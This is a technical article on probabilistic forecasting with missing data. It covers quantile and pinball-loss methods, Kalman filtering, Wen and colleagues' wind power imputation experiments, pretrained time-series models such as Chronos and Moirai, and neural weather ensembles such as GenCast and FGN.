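The simplest direct method assumes a shape for the distribution and predicts its parameters. For a normal distribution, a neural network takes the inputs $x$ and returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Training minimises the average over past rows of

$$\ln \sigma(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2}.$$

The second term penalises misses that are large compared with the stated spread, and the first penalises a wide spread.

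Wind power doesn't fit a normal curve well. A normal forecast with a mean of 90% of a farm's capacity and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a 16% chance that output exceeds capacity, which is impossible. One remedy is to model the log-odds, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, where $y$ is output as a share of capacity. If the log-odds are normal with mean 2.2 and standard deviation 0.8, the median output is 90% of capacity and the 95% interval runs from 65% to 98%. Wen and colleagues apply a generalised version of this transformation to their wind data.

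A normalising flow learns the transformation from the data. It starts from a standard normal variable $Z$ and passes it through a chain of simple increasing functions, whose combined effect is $Y = f(Z)$. The density of the outcome is then

$$p_Y(y) = p_Z\!\left(f^{-1}(y)\right)\left|\frac{d f^{-1}(y)}{dy}\right|,$$

where the derivative lowers the density wherever $f$ stretches values apart. With enough links in the chain, the bell curve can become skewed or two-peaked. Because $f$ is increasing, the 95th percentile of $Z$, 1.645, maps straight to the 95th percentile of $Y$.

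### The pinball loss

Quantile regression assumes no shape at all. The forecaster picks a level $\alpha$, such as 90%, and trains a model to predict the value $q$ that the outcome will stay below with that probability. The training error is the pinball loss:

$$\ell_\alpha(y, q) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\alpha)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At the 90% level, the loss is 3.6 when the outcome is 4 km/h above the forecast and 0.4 when it is 4 km/h below. The bakery faced the same kind of loss, with a ratio of three to one instead of nine to one.

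Suppose that ten past days with the same inputs had wind speeds of 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 23 km/h. These are the losses for three candidate forecasts of the 90th percentile:

| Forecast | Total distance to lower speeds | Total distance to higher speeds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | 12 | (0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 12) ÷ 10 = 1.30 |
| 18 | 45 | 5 | (0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 5) ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
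| 25 | 110 | 0 | (0.1 × 110) ÷ 10 = 1.10 |

Every forecast from 18 to 23 has the minimum loss of 0.90. In real data, few rows have the same inputs, so a model has to pool similar rows.

The pinball loss is closely related to the CRPS. Averaging it over all levels and doubling the result gives

$$\text{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \ell_\alpha(y, q_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

A quantile model that covers many levels therefore trains on nearly the same measure that researchers use to score it.

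If the forecaster fits each quantile level separately, the predicted quantiles can cross. Suppose the fitted 90th percentile is $4 + x$ and the fitted 95th is $6 + 0.8x$. When $x$ is 15, the 90th percentile is 19 and the 95th is 18, which is impossible because the 95th can't be lower than the 90th. Sorting the predictions puts them in order but doesn't correct the fitted equations. Percentiles taken from a set of draws never cross, because they come from one sorted list.

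### Exact answers for normal variables

If all the columns of the forecasting table are jointly normal, an exact formula covers every pattern of gaps. Write $\mu$ for the means, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix and $o$ for the observed inputs. The predictive distribution is normal, with

$$E[Y \mid x_o] = \mu_Y + \Sigma_{Yo}\Sigma_{oo}^{-1}(x_o - \mu_o), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x_o) = \Sigma_{YY} - \Sigma_{Yo}\Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\Sigma_{oY}.$$

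When an input goes missing, the forecaster deletes its row and column from the matrix and recalculates.

For a time series, the Kalman filter does this one step at a time. It keeps a mean $m$ and a variance $P$ for the current wind speed. Under the wind rule from the earlier examples, each new day changes them to

$$m \leftarrow 10 + 0.8\,(m - 10), \qquad P \leftarrow 0.64\,P + 4.$$

If a reading $y$ arrives, with error variance $R$, the filter then corrects both numbers:

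$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + K(y - m), \qquad P \leftarrow (1 - K)\,P.$$

If no reading arrives, the filter skips the correction. For example, an exact reading of 15 on Thursday gives $m = 15$ and $P = 0$. Friday's values are $m = 14$ and $P = 4$. The sensor then fails, and Saturday's values are $m = 13.2$ and $P = 6.56$. The chain of random fills took several rounds to get close to those numbers. With only the oldest of six readings available, it needed more than ten rounds, while the filter gets the exact mean in six steps.

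If Saturday's sensor then reads 16 with an error variance of 3.28 (half of $P$), the correction factor $K$ is 2/3. The estimate rises to 15.1 and its variance falls to 2.2.

R. H. Jones used the Kalman filter in 1980 to fit linear time series models to data with gaps, and Kohn and Ansley extended the approach in 1986. Wen and colleagues describe these methods as restricted to linear models and point forecasts. The methods do require linear models, but the filter computes a variance along with the mean, so with normal noise it gives the whole predictive distribution rather than only a point forecast. Running a Kalman filter on the transformed wind data as a benchmark would have taken little effort, but none of the three wind papers by Wen and colleagues includes one.

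### One model per pattern

A forecaster who doesn't want to assume normality can train a separate model for every combination of missing inputs. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ combinations. Six hourly readings have 64, which is manageable, but the training rows spread very unevenly among them. Seven years of hourly data, with 80% of the record for training and 20% of readings missing at random, would divide up roughly as follows (leaving out rows with no recorded outcome):

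| Missing inputs | Number of patterns | Training rows for each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,300 |
| 1 | 6 | 2,570 |
| 2 | 15 | 640 |
| 3 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 or 3 |

If the gaps carry no information, the forecaster can train each model on every row that has the inputs it uses, even if the rows' patterns of gaps differ. A model that uses three particular readings then has about 20,000 training rows instead of 160. Mixing the patterns loses any information the gaps do carry.

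*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) points out that correctly specified models for each pattern of missing inputs converge on the right predictions whatever causes the gaps, but that rare patterns make the estimates unstable. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) compares this approach with imputation for logistic regression. Multiple imputation by chained equations was among the best methods in its tests. Including the outcome in the imputation was necessary for accurate probabilities, but not for accurate yes-or-no classifications.

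Decision trees can learn from missing values with less computation. *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) describes trees in which training also determines, at each split, whether rows with a missing value go left or right. A single model then handles every pattern of missing values, and a forecaster could train it with the pinball loss.

### One network for all patterns

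*Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values* (Wen, 2023) replaces the $2^d$ models with one neural network. Its inputs are the readings, with 0 in each gap, and a list of which readings are missing. Each of the first ten layers multiplies the current values by learned weights and adds the original readings. All but the tenth also reset the missing positions to zero. A final adjustment adds a learned constant for each missing input. The output depends on which readings are missing, although the network uses the same weights for every pattern.

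A linear example shows how fixed weights can do this. Suppose yesterday's and today's wind speeds, measured as differences from the average of 10 km/h, have a correlation of 0.8. Each layer replaces each value with its original reading minus 0.8 times the other value. If both readings are 5, both values go from 5 to 1, 4.2 and 1.64, and eventually settle at 2.78. The forecast for tomorrow is 0.64 times yesterday's settled value plus 0.8 times today's. This gives 4, or 14 km/h, which matches the wind rule when today's speed is 15 km/h.

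If today's reading is missing, every layer holds its value at 0. Yesterday's value stays at 5 and the forecast is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, or 13.2 km/h, which is also right. Le Morvan, Josse and other researchers introduced layers of this kind in 2020 as NeuMiss. Ten layers are not quite enough for the values in this example to converge, but training can find weights that converge in fewer layers.

The second part of Wen's network predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5. It predicts the lowest one, then adds a nonnegative amount to get each next one, so the quantiles never cross. But the network has to calculate them in order, which makes it harder to speed up on a graphics processor. In one of Wen's tests, an ordinary quantile regression produced quantiles that crossed, and its intervals were wider than the constrained network's.

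### What each method delivers

| | Draws from a joint model | Quantile regression | Normal density or flow | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several hours together | Yes, with a column for each hour | No | Only if the model covers the hours jointly | Yes |
| Tails | Limited by $L$ and the donors | Only the fitted levels | Depend on the assumed or learned shape | Normal |
| Crossing quantiles | Never | Possible unless ruled out by design | Never | Never |
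| Missing inputs | Any pattern | Need imputation or an adaptive model | Need imputation or an adaptive model | Any pattern |
| Work per forecast | Many draws | One calculation | One calculation | One calculation |

A grid operator cannot work out from separate quantiles for 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. how likely output is to be low in both hours. The operator can estimate this probability from draws, but only if the forecaster draws values for the two hours jointly. Wen and colleagues fit a separate table for each forecast horizon, with one future column in each, so their published system doesn't produce joint scenarios either. Adding more future columns would be a natural extension.

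Nineteen quantiles ending at 95% are also not enough for a 95% interval, which needs the 2.5% and 97.5% levels. The forecaster can add levels, but there are few outcomes from which to estimate the most extreme ones. With 39,000 training rows, only about 39 outcomes lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a model must be fitted to show how that percentile varies with the inputs. Draws taken from past outcomes have the same problem.

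### The wind farm experiments

Wen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these methods. They removed between 5% and 50% of the values from artificial series of 8,760 hourly values and repeated each test 100 times. As the share of missing values rose, errors grew and results varied more between repetitions. Adding a second, related series improved the forecasts, but made them worse when more than 30% of that series was missing. An extra input could not make forecasts worse under a correct joint model, so the loss must come from errors in fitting.

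The main experiments use the WIND Toolkit, a data set of simulated output for sites across the United States. Wen and colleagues took three wind farms in South Carolina, all within a 150 km area, with hourly values from 2007 to 2013. The record is complete, so they removed 20% of the hours at random in one test and 600 blocks of 5 to 30 hours in another. They forecast one farm's output from its previous six readings, training on 80% of the record and testing on the rest.

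These are the errors of the point forecasts, as a percentage of capacity:

| Method | Random gaps, 1 hour ahead | Random gaps, 6 hours | Blocks, 1 hour | Blocks, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last available reading | 16.8 | 32.7 | 15.8 | 32.9 |
| Mean imputation, then random forest | 17.7 | 28.2 | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| missForest imputation, then random forest | 16.1 | 28.0 | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| DeepAR (a neural network that fills gaps as it goes) | 17.0 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 30.9 |
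| Universal imputation, copula | 17.3 | 30.6 | 16.4 | 30.6 |
| Universal imputation, chained equations | 15.9 | 27.9 | 14.9 | 28.1 |
| Random forest on complete data | 14.6 | 27.6 | 14.6 | 27.6 |

With random gaps, universal imputation by chained equations slightly outperformed the better impute-then-predict forest, 15.9 against 16.1. When 10% of the hours were missing, the lead shrank to 15.1 against 15.2. When the gaps came in blocks, universal imputation was no better than the forest.

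The number of affected forecasts explains much of this. When 20% of hours are missing at random, about 74% of rows have at least one gap among their six inputs. A block of missing hours affects the one-hour forecast only for the six hours after it ends, because the researchers could not score hours inside the block. Six hundred blocks therefore affect about 7% of the scored hours. In the first of the six hours after a block, there are usually no observed inputs to impute from.

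Universal imputation has a clearer lead in the probabilistic forecasts. The table shows the CRPS, again as a percentage of capacity. Climatology always forecasts the distribution of all past outcomes.

| Method | Random gaps, 1 hour ahead | Random gaps, 6 hours | Blocks, 1 hour | Blocks, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Mean imputation, then normal density | 9.2 | 15.9 | 7.0 | 15.7 |
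| missForest imputation, then normal density | 7.5 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| missForest imputation, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 15.4 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| DeepAR | 7.8 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Universal imputation, copula | 11.5 | 22.4 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Universal imputation, chained equations | 6.9 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Quantile regression on complete data | 6.9 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 15.1 |

Imputing the future along with the inputs does not guarantee a good forecast. The copula method, a joint model that assumes normality after transforming each column, also imputes both, but its six-hour-ahead forecasts scored worse than climatology, which ignores recent readings.

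Wen and colleagues also retrained a model without one particular input. When that input was missing, the retrained model had an RMSE of 15.3, compared with 15.0 for universal imputation. They call the input the last feature, but it was probably the oldest of the six readings, because repeating the latest reading still gave an RMSE of 15.8 in this test. Losing that input matters little, and the test provides little evidence about pattern models. In an earlier comparison on wind farm data, Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie (2020) found that retraining without the missing inputs worked better than imputing them at the forecasting stage.

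### Better handling of gaps or a better learner?

Measured by CRPS, universal imputation with a fifth of the readings missing matched quantile regression on complete data one hour ahead and beat it six hours ahead. Removing data cannot add information, so the quantile model must have been weaker for some other reason. Wen and colleagues suspect overfitting. The share of outcomes below the quantile model's predicted quantiles was off by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for universal imputation. Chained equations used random forests and matching, while the quantile model used boosted trees, which add up many small trees, so the methods differed in their learners as well as in how they handled missing readings.

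The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the learner and the handling of missing data each contributed to universal imputation's 0.9-point lead over quantile regression. Universal imputation scored 6.9 with 20% missing and 6.6 with 10% missing, so it might score about 6.3 with nothing missing. If so, missing data worsened its score by 0.6. Missing data worsened quantile regression's score by 0.9, from 6.9 on complete data to 7.8 on imputed inputs. Better handling of missing data would then account for only about 0.3 of the lead, and the learner for the rest.

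The block experiment supports this reading. About 93% of the scored one-hour forecasts had complete inputs, yet universal imputation scored 0.7 better than quantile regression overall. If that difference came only from the other 7%, universal imputation would have to score ten points better on those forecasts. Badly filled training rows could explain some of the difference, but quantile regression trained on complete data also scored worse than universal imputation, 6.9 against 6.5.

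The RMSE results are a cleaner test because both sides of the comparison include random forests. Universal imputation beats the better impute-then-predict forest by at most 0.2 points at one hour and 0.3 at two hours.

### Two faster successors

Universal imputation by chained equations took 41 minutes to train, and training it on data from all three farms would take more than two hours. Later papers try to reduce the training time.

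The 2024 generative model by Wen and colleagues still imputes the future with random draws, but one network generates the whole row at once. It trained in 7 minutes and scored 7.3 with 20% of the data missing, against 6.9 for chained equations. Its normalising flow shapes the distribution of the hidden random numbers, not the forecast itself. Replacing the flow with a normal distribution raised the score to 7.5. The number of hidden samples that the network averages over in training had a larger effect, with a score of 7.8 for one sample and 7.3 for fifty. Adding readings from the neighbouring farms lowered the score from 7.3 to 6.9, or to 7.1 when 20% of those readings were also missing.

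Wen's adaptive quantile network trained in 6 minutes. These are its CRPS values one hour ahead:

| Method | 20% random gaps | 300 blocks | Readings above 87% of capacity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive quantile network | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Universal imputation, chained equations | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Imputation, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Quantile regression on complete data | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
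| Climatology | 18.6 | 18.6 | 15.4 |

The direct method was slightly worse with random gaps and slightly better with blocks, but the block result is doubtful. Of the twelve block-gap scores that Wen lists for the imputation-based methods (four methods at three horizons), eleven are identical to scores that Wen and colleagues had published for 10% random gaps. The 6.4 and the 6.6 may therefore come from different types of gaps. One of the repeated scores, 11.9 for universal imputation at three hours, is probably a misprint, because the same method scored 10.9 with twice as much data missing.

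The last comparison in the table uses different evidence, but the first two have a further problem. Random gaps and blocks should not affect the quantile model trained on complete data, yet its score moves from 6.9 to 6.3. This unexplained change of 0.6 is at least twice as large as the differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between methods, so those differences mean little.

The papers give no error bars for these scores. Chance variation from the test hours is probably small, about 0.07 if the standard deviation of the hourly scores is close to their mean and the scores are nearly independent. Nobody knows how much the scores would change with new random gaps or refitted models. All three papers have the same lead author, Honglin Wen, and the same source of simulated output, so they amount to one line of evidence about one region.

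The 41-minute training time may not matter if the forecaster retrains the model once a month, and issuing a forecast took only about 0.01 seconds. Training time becomes a serious problem with hundreds of inputs or daily retraining.

### When a gap means strong wind

In the test that removes readings above 87% of capacity, the values are missing not at random. Wen has in mind an attacker who blocks the data when output is high. Universal imputation fills the gaps with values like the recorded ones, which are all below 87%, although the missing values are all above it. Its predicted quantiles became clearly unreliable, and the adaptive network, which learns what usually follows a gap, scored better.

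The failed wind sensor shows why more draws cannot help. Today's speed $X$ is normal with mean 12 and variance 9, but suppose now that the sensor cuts out above 15 km/h. A blank reading therefore means that $X$ is above 15, where its average is 16.6. By the wind rule, tomorrow's speed has a mean of 15.3 and a variance of 5.1. A forecaster who fills the gap from recorded values draws speeds below 15, with an average of 11.1, and forecasts 10.9 for tomorrow. The bias is 4.35 km/h, and the expected squared error is

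$$5.1 + 4.35^2 + \frac{7.6}{L},$$

where 7.6 is the variance of the draws.

| Draws | RMSE (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.98 |
| 100 | 4.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.91 |
| Correct mean, for comparison | 2.27 |

A forecaster who knows about the cut-off can remove the bias by drawing $X$ from the part of its distribution above 15. Wen and colleagues say that universal imputation could be extended in this way by explicitly modelling why values go missing.

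Wen describes the adaptive network as applicable under every missingness mechanism, but it trains only on rows with a recorded outcome. This is harmless if the outcomes are missing at random given the inputs. But when high readings go missing, high outcomes are lost from both the training and test data. The fall in climatology's score from 18.6 to 15.4 is a sign of this loss.

In the wind example, suppose the sensor also misses tomorrow's speed if it is above 15. The recorded speeds on days after a blank then average only 13.3, while the true average is 15.3. A model trained on those days would forecast 13.3 and look unbiased when tested on recorded speeds. The network's score of 6.0 therefore shows only that it predicts recorded outputs well. A grid operator also needs forecasts for the hours near full capacity, but the network has no training data for them. Recovering the lost outcomes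 later, perhaps from billing meters, would solve the problem for future training.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Independent work supports adapting forecasts to missing inputs, but mostly by comparison with weak forms of imputation. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) forecasts the output of a wind plant in New York State from 15 minutes to 4 hours ahead. The inputs include the three latest readings from each of eight neighbouring plants. An algorithm sorts the possible combinations of missing readings into a few groups. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, it splits them first by whether the plant's own latest reading is available, then by whether a highly correlated neighbour's is.

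Each group has two sets of weights. The first is for the case where the group has the most inputs available. The second is trained for the worst combinations in the group and changes with each missing input. The training data are complete, so the method does not need past examples of missing inputs.

When gaps lasted only 15 minutes, filling them with the last available reading worked best, though the adaptive models were close behind. For longer gaps the adaptive models were clearly better. In the hardest test, where about two thirds of the readings were missing and gaps lasted two and a half hours on average, the number of groups had this effect on the linear model:

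| Groups | RMSE (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.06 |
| 20 | 7.51 |
| 50 | 7.45 |
| 100 | 7.43 |

The adaptive models needed only two groups to beat imputation. With no data missing, the same kind of model had an error of 2.58%, so going from one group to 100 removed nearly two thirds of the error added by the missing data. The study compared point forecasts and filled in each missing value with a single guess, so it cannot show whether random draws would have done as well as the adaptive models.

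*Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) argues that imputing first can make forecasts less accurate. On a traffic data set with 40% of values missing, imputation raised the average absolute error of TimeXer, a neural forecasting model, from 0.125 to 0.135. But the same imputation lowered the error of DLinear, a simpler linear model, from 0.156 to 0.148. The paper's own direct method had the lowest error, 0.093. This comparison also covers single imputation and point forecasts.

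Research on drawing missing values has continued separately. *Latent-driven Imputation and Forecasting for partially observed Time Series (LIFTS)* (2026) introduces a joint model for imputation and forecasting. On simulated data with 50% or 80% of values missing, the model had a lower CRPS than three other methods that produce multiple imputations. The solar study by Pashmchi and colleagues compares multiple imputation with single imputation but includes no direct method designed to handle gaps.

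None of these independent studies compares multiple imputation with an adaptive direct method by scoring the full predictive distribution. A fair test could use the same kind of trees for both methods, with imputation using them inside chained equations and direct estimation using them as quantile trees that route missing values themselves. Repeating the test with new gaps in the data from several real wind farms would show whether differences of 0.2 or 0.3 in the CRPS are more than noise.

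## Random samples from neural networks and language models

Many neural networks give a different forecast each time they run, because they take random noise as an input or because their output is sampled at random. Such a forecast counts as an imputation of the future value if it is a possible outcome and appears about as often as that outcome occurs in the same circumstances. The forecaster can then average the runs, or count how many exceed a threshold, as with any other set of draws.

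Random variation alone does not make a network's outputs draws from the predictive distribution. Suppose a network trained on squared error has learned the wind rule and forecasts 14 km/h for tomorrow from a reading of 15 today. If the forecaster adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reading, the forecasts will have a standard deviation of 0.4, but tomorrow's speed has a standard deviation of 2. The network estimates the mean of tomorrow's speed, so the spread of its forecasts measures only how much that estimate changes with the input.

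Programs that pick an output from a list of probabilities often have a "temperature" setting, which can also distort the draws. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so if one of two outcomes has a probability of 70%, the program picks it 84% of the time.

### Sampling a path step by step

To forecast several days ahead, a network can draw tomorrow's value, add it to the record as if a sensor had measured it, and draw the next day's value using the extended record. Repeating these steps produces one possible path. Thompson and Miller simulated futures the same way in 1986, without a neural network.

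Path sampling averages over the values between today and the forecast day, just as the earlier draws averaged over a missing reading. Suppose today's reading is 15 km/h. If the draw for tomorrow is 17, the distribution for the next day is centred on 15.6, and if the draw is 12, it is centred on 11.6. Over many paths, the second day's values have a mean of 13.2 and a variance of 6.56, which match the Kalman filter's exact results.

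Errors can build up along a path, because each step starts from the output of the last. Suppose the network has learned a slope of 0.9 when the true slope is 0.8. Its mean forecast is 0.5 km/h too high for tomorrow, 0.85 too high for the day after and 1.3 too high after six days. The bias then fades as both the forecast and the true mean return to 10 km/h, but the spread stays too wide. Far ahead, the sampled speeds have a standard deviation of 4.6 km/h instead of 3.3.

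DeepAR, which Amazon researchers published in 2017, samples paths in this way. At each step the network outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and the program draws the next value from it. Forecasters have to train DeepAR on the data set they want to forecast. More recent pretrained models learn from a large collection of time series and can then forecast a new series without further training.

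Amazon's first Chronos model, released in 2024, borrowed its method from language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a fixed list. According to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), Chronos divides each value by the average absolute value of the series and assigns the result to one of many bins. To forecast the next value, the network gives each bin a probability and the program picks one at random. The process then repeats for the value after that.

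Chronos has about 4,000 bins, which cover values up to about 15 times the series' average size, and this limits the range and precision of its forecasts. For a series that averages 10, neighbouring bins are 0.07 apart. For temperatures in kelvin, which average about 288, they are 2.1 degrees apart, which is too coarse for most weather forecasts.

### The move to direct quantiles

Later versions of Chronos output quantiles directly instead of drawing samples. According to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), Chronos-Bolt outputs several quantiles for each of the next 64 time steps at once and feeds its predictions back only for longer forecasts. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every step of the forecast. Google's TimesFM also outputs fixed quantiles, according to *Beyond Accuracy*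 (2025), a study of calibration.

Salesforce made the same change in the second version of its model, Moirai. The first version predicted a mixture of distributions and typically drew 100 samples at each step. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mixture worked less well in practice and made the model harder to design and train, partly because outliers could destabilise training. The second version uses the pinball loss, which is less sensitive to outliers and closely related to the CRPS that benchmarks use.

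They also tested their changes one at a time. The table gives the CRPS and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which scores point forecasts. Both are relative to a baseline that repeats the previous season's value, and lower is better.

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of distributions, old training data | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| Mixture of distributions, new training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
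| Nine quantiles instead of the mixture | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Nine quantiles, all fed back for later steps | 0.736 | 0.533 |

Switching to quantiles lowered the CRPS by about 5%. With 100 samples, sampling error should add only about 1% to the score, so most of the improvement probably came from training with a different loss. The new training data improved the CRPS more than the switch to quantiles did.

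The method in the last row of the table is a partial return to path sampling. When a forecast extends beyond what the network predicts in one pass, the program makes nine copies of the record and adds a different one of the nine quantiles to each. These nine values approximate the whole distribution of the first step. The network then predicts nine new quantiles from each extended record, and the program reduces the resulting 81 values to nine.

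This approximation can be poor because the nine levels, which run from 10% to 90%, leave out the tails. Applied to the wind rule one day at a time, starting from a reading of 15, the procedure gives an 80% interval of 10.6 to 15.8 km/h for the day after tomorrow. The correct interval is 9.9 to 16.5 km/h, so the narrower one covers only 68% of outcomes. Feeding back only the median gives the same interval to one decimal place. Moirai 2.0 predicts many steps at once and so needs few such rounds, which limits the error.

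Some pretrained models still forecast by sampling. Sundial learns to turn random noise into possible futures, and Datadog's Toto 1.0 draws from a mixture of distributions. The next table compares them with quantile models on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, using results from Ansari and colleagues' 2025 paper. The skill score is the average percentage improvement in quantile loss over the seasonal baseline.

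| Model | Output | Skill score | Median running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 47.3 | 3.6 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 42.6 | 1.4 |
| Toto 1.0 | Samples | 40.7 | 90.7 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Quantiles | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantiles | 38.9 | 1.0 |
| Sundial | Samples | 33.4 | 35.6 |

Toto scored higher than two of the quantile models but took 25 times as long as Chronos-2. On another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, Sundial had a higher skill score than Chronos-Bolt, 44.1 against 42.6. The models differ in size, design and training data, so these results are better evidence of how long sampling takes than of how accurate it is.

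*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), an extended paper on the same model, describes step-by-step generation as computationally demanding and reports that the model can forecast 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. It also reports that the model is a thousand times faster than TFT, the best probabilistic model that needs training for each task. TFT also predicts quantiles, so this speedup comes from skipping the training, not from avoiding samples. As of October 2026, Chronos-2 had the highest average accuracy on fev-bench, and its prediction intervals were the best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons with other models that output extreme quantiles.

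### What separate quantiles leave out

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) notes that users of Chronos-2 can estimate other percentiles by interpolating between the 21 quantile levels. But a battery owner earns the difference between the prices in two hours, and separate quantiles for each hour do not determine the distribution of that difference. For the same reason, the grid operator could not use separate quantiles to calculate the chance of low output in both hours.

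The same problem affects any total or average over time. Suppose today's wind speed is 15 km/h and someone needs a forecast of the average over the next seven days. A perfect quantile model would give the right distribution for each day. The mean for the week follows directly, at 12.3 km/h, but the spread depends on what the forecaster assumes about the days together:

| Method | Standard deviation of the weekly average (km/h) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
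|---|---|---|
| Treat the days as independent | 1.1 | 67% |
| Average the same quantile across all seven days | 2.9 | 99% |
| Sample whole paths | 2.2 | 95% |

The average of the seven days' 90th percentiles equals the 90th percentile of the weekly average only if the days are all high or low together. Daily wind speeds are correlated, but not that strongly. The forecaster could add correlations estimated from past data, or forecast weekly averages directly, although the weekly forecasts might then disagree with the daily ones.

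Ansari and colleagues (2026) measured a similar mismatch across regions in Australian tourism data by comparing Chronos-2's direct forecast of a total with the sum of its forecasts for the parts. On monthly data, the two differed by 15.2% on average when the model forecast each series alone, and by 4.4% when it processed all the series together. The quarterly figures were 3.8% and 2.0%. A smaller gap means the forecasts are more consistent, but it does not show that the forecast for the total has the right spread.

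### Weather forecasts as a large-scale test

A global weather forecast contains millions of values that have to be consistent with one another, so weather services need to sample complete paths. They have traditionally done this by running a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. The standard for comparison is ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

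*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network from Google DeepMind that samples such paths. The network is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it in repeated passes into a realistic weather map. It uses the two most recent weather states to generate a map of conditions 12 hours later, then feeds that map back in to generate the next one. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and different noise gives a different path.

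The researchers compared GenCast with ENS, using 50 paths from each, on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. They also tested GraphCast, an earlier network that gives a single forecast, by running it from randomly altered starting conditions. This table shows how often each network had a better CRPS than ENS:

| What the forecast was scored on | GenCast | GraphCast with altered starts |
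|---|---|---|
| Weather at individual locations | 97.4% | 27% |
| Regional averages | 98.1% | 23.9% |
| Regional maximums | 97.6% | 7.0% |

GraphCast has the same problem as the network with noise added to its inputs. It was trained to minimize squared error, so its runs tend towards smooth averages, and their spread was consistently too small. Smoothing removes extremes, so it does the most harm to forecasts of regional maximums.

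The average of GenCast's paths is also a good point forecast. Its RMSE was as good as or better than the ENS average's on 96% of targets, and significantly better on 82%. On a map the average looks blurry, much like a GraphCast forecast, because the paths have weather systems in different places.

Averaging also distorts wind speed, because the models represent wind as an eastward and a northward component. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 km/h from the west or from the east, both components average zero, which would imply calm weather. GraphCast badly underestimates wind speeds for this reason. Calculating the speed on each GenCast path before averaging almost eliminates the bias.

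Price and colleagues also converted forecast wind speeds to power at 5,344 wind farm locations and added up the power within each region. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than ENS's for the first two days. Price and colleagues used an idealised power curve and compared the results with estimates from weather analyses, not with metered output, so this tests forecasts of regional wind patterns more than forecasts of real wind farm output.

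GenCast's main drawback is speed, since each step takes many passes through the network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, FGN, that needs only one pass per step. FGN produces a 15-day path in under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast, although its network is larger and it takes twice as many steps. Its CRPS is 6.5% better on average than GenCast's, and the RMSE of its ensemble mean is 5.8% better.

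FGN is trained on the fair CRPS at each location separately, using two sampled forecasts at a time. With two samples, the ordinary CRPS would reward a spread far below the true one. Scoring each location separately does not test whether the joint forecast across locations is realistic, just as good quantiles for each day do not determine the distribution of the weekly average. FGN still beats GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maximums.

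Alet and colleagues think this is because a single set of 32 random numbers affects all 87 million output values, so the network cannot vary one location independently of its neighbours. The easiest way to get every location right may then be to learn how they vary together. This does not guarantee realistic maps, and some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that do not occur in real weather.

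FGN also averages over uncertainty about the model. The researchers trained four networks from different random starting points and generated 14 of the 56 paths with each. One of the original networks sometimes produced unstable forecasts, so they had to retrain it. To limit the errors that build up along a path, they ended training with sequences of up to eight steps in which the network used its own output as input.

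*WeatherNext 3* uses the same approach but produces its 64 paths with only two separately trained networks. To keep enough spread when forecasting, it switches off a random selection of the network's connections and draws a new selection for each path and step. In training, all the paths share one selection. A network learns to match its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather, and the extra variation helps make up the difference.

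The European Centre has also moved from diffusion to training on the CRPS. Its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational on 1 July 2025 with 51 forecasts. It replaced an experimental diffusion version (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% over physical models for surface temperature and other measures. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report gains of up to 25% but find that the physical ensemble was still better for wind speed 10 metres above the ground.

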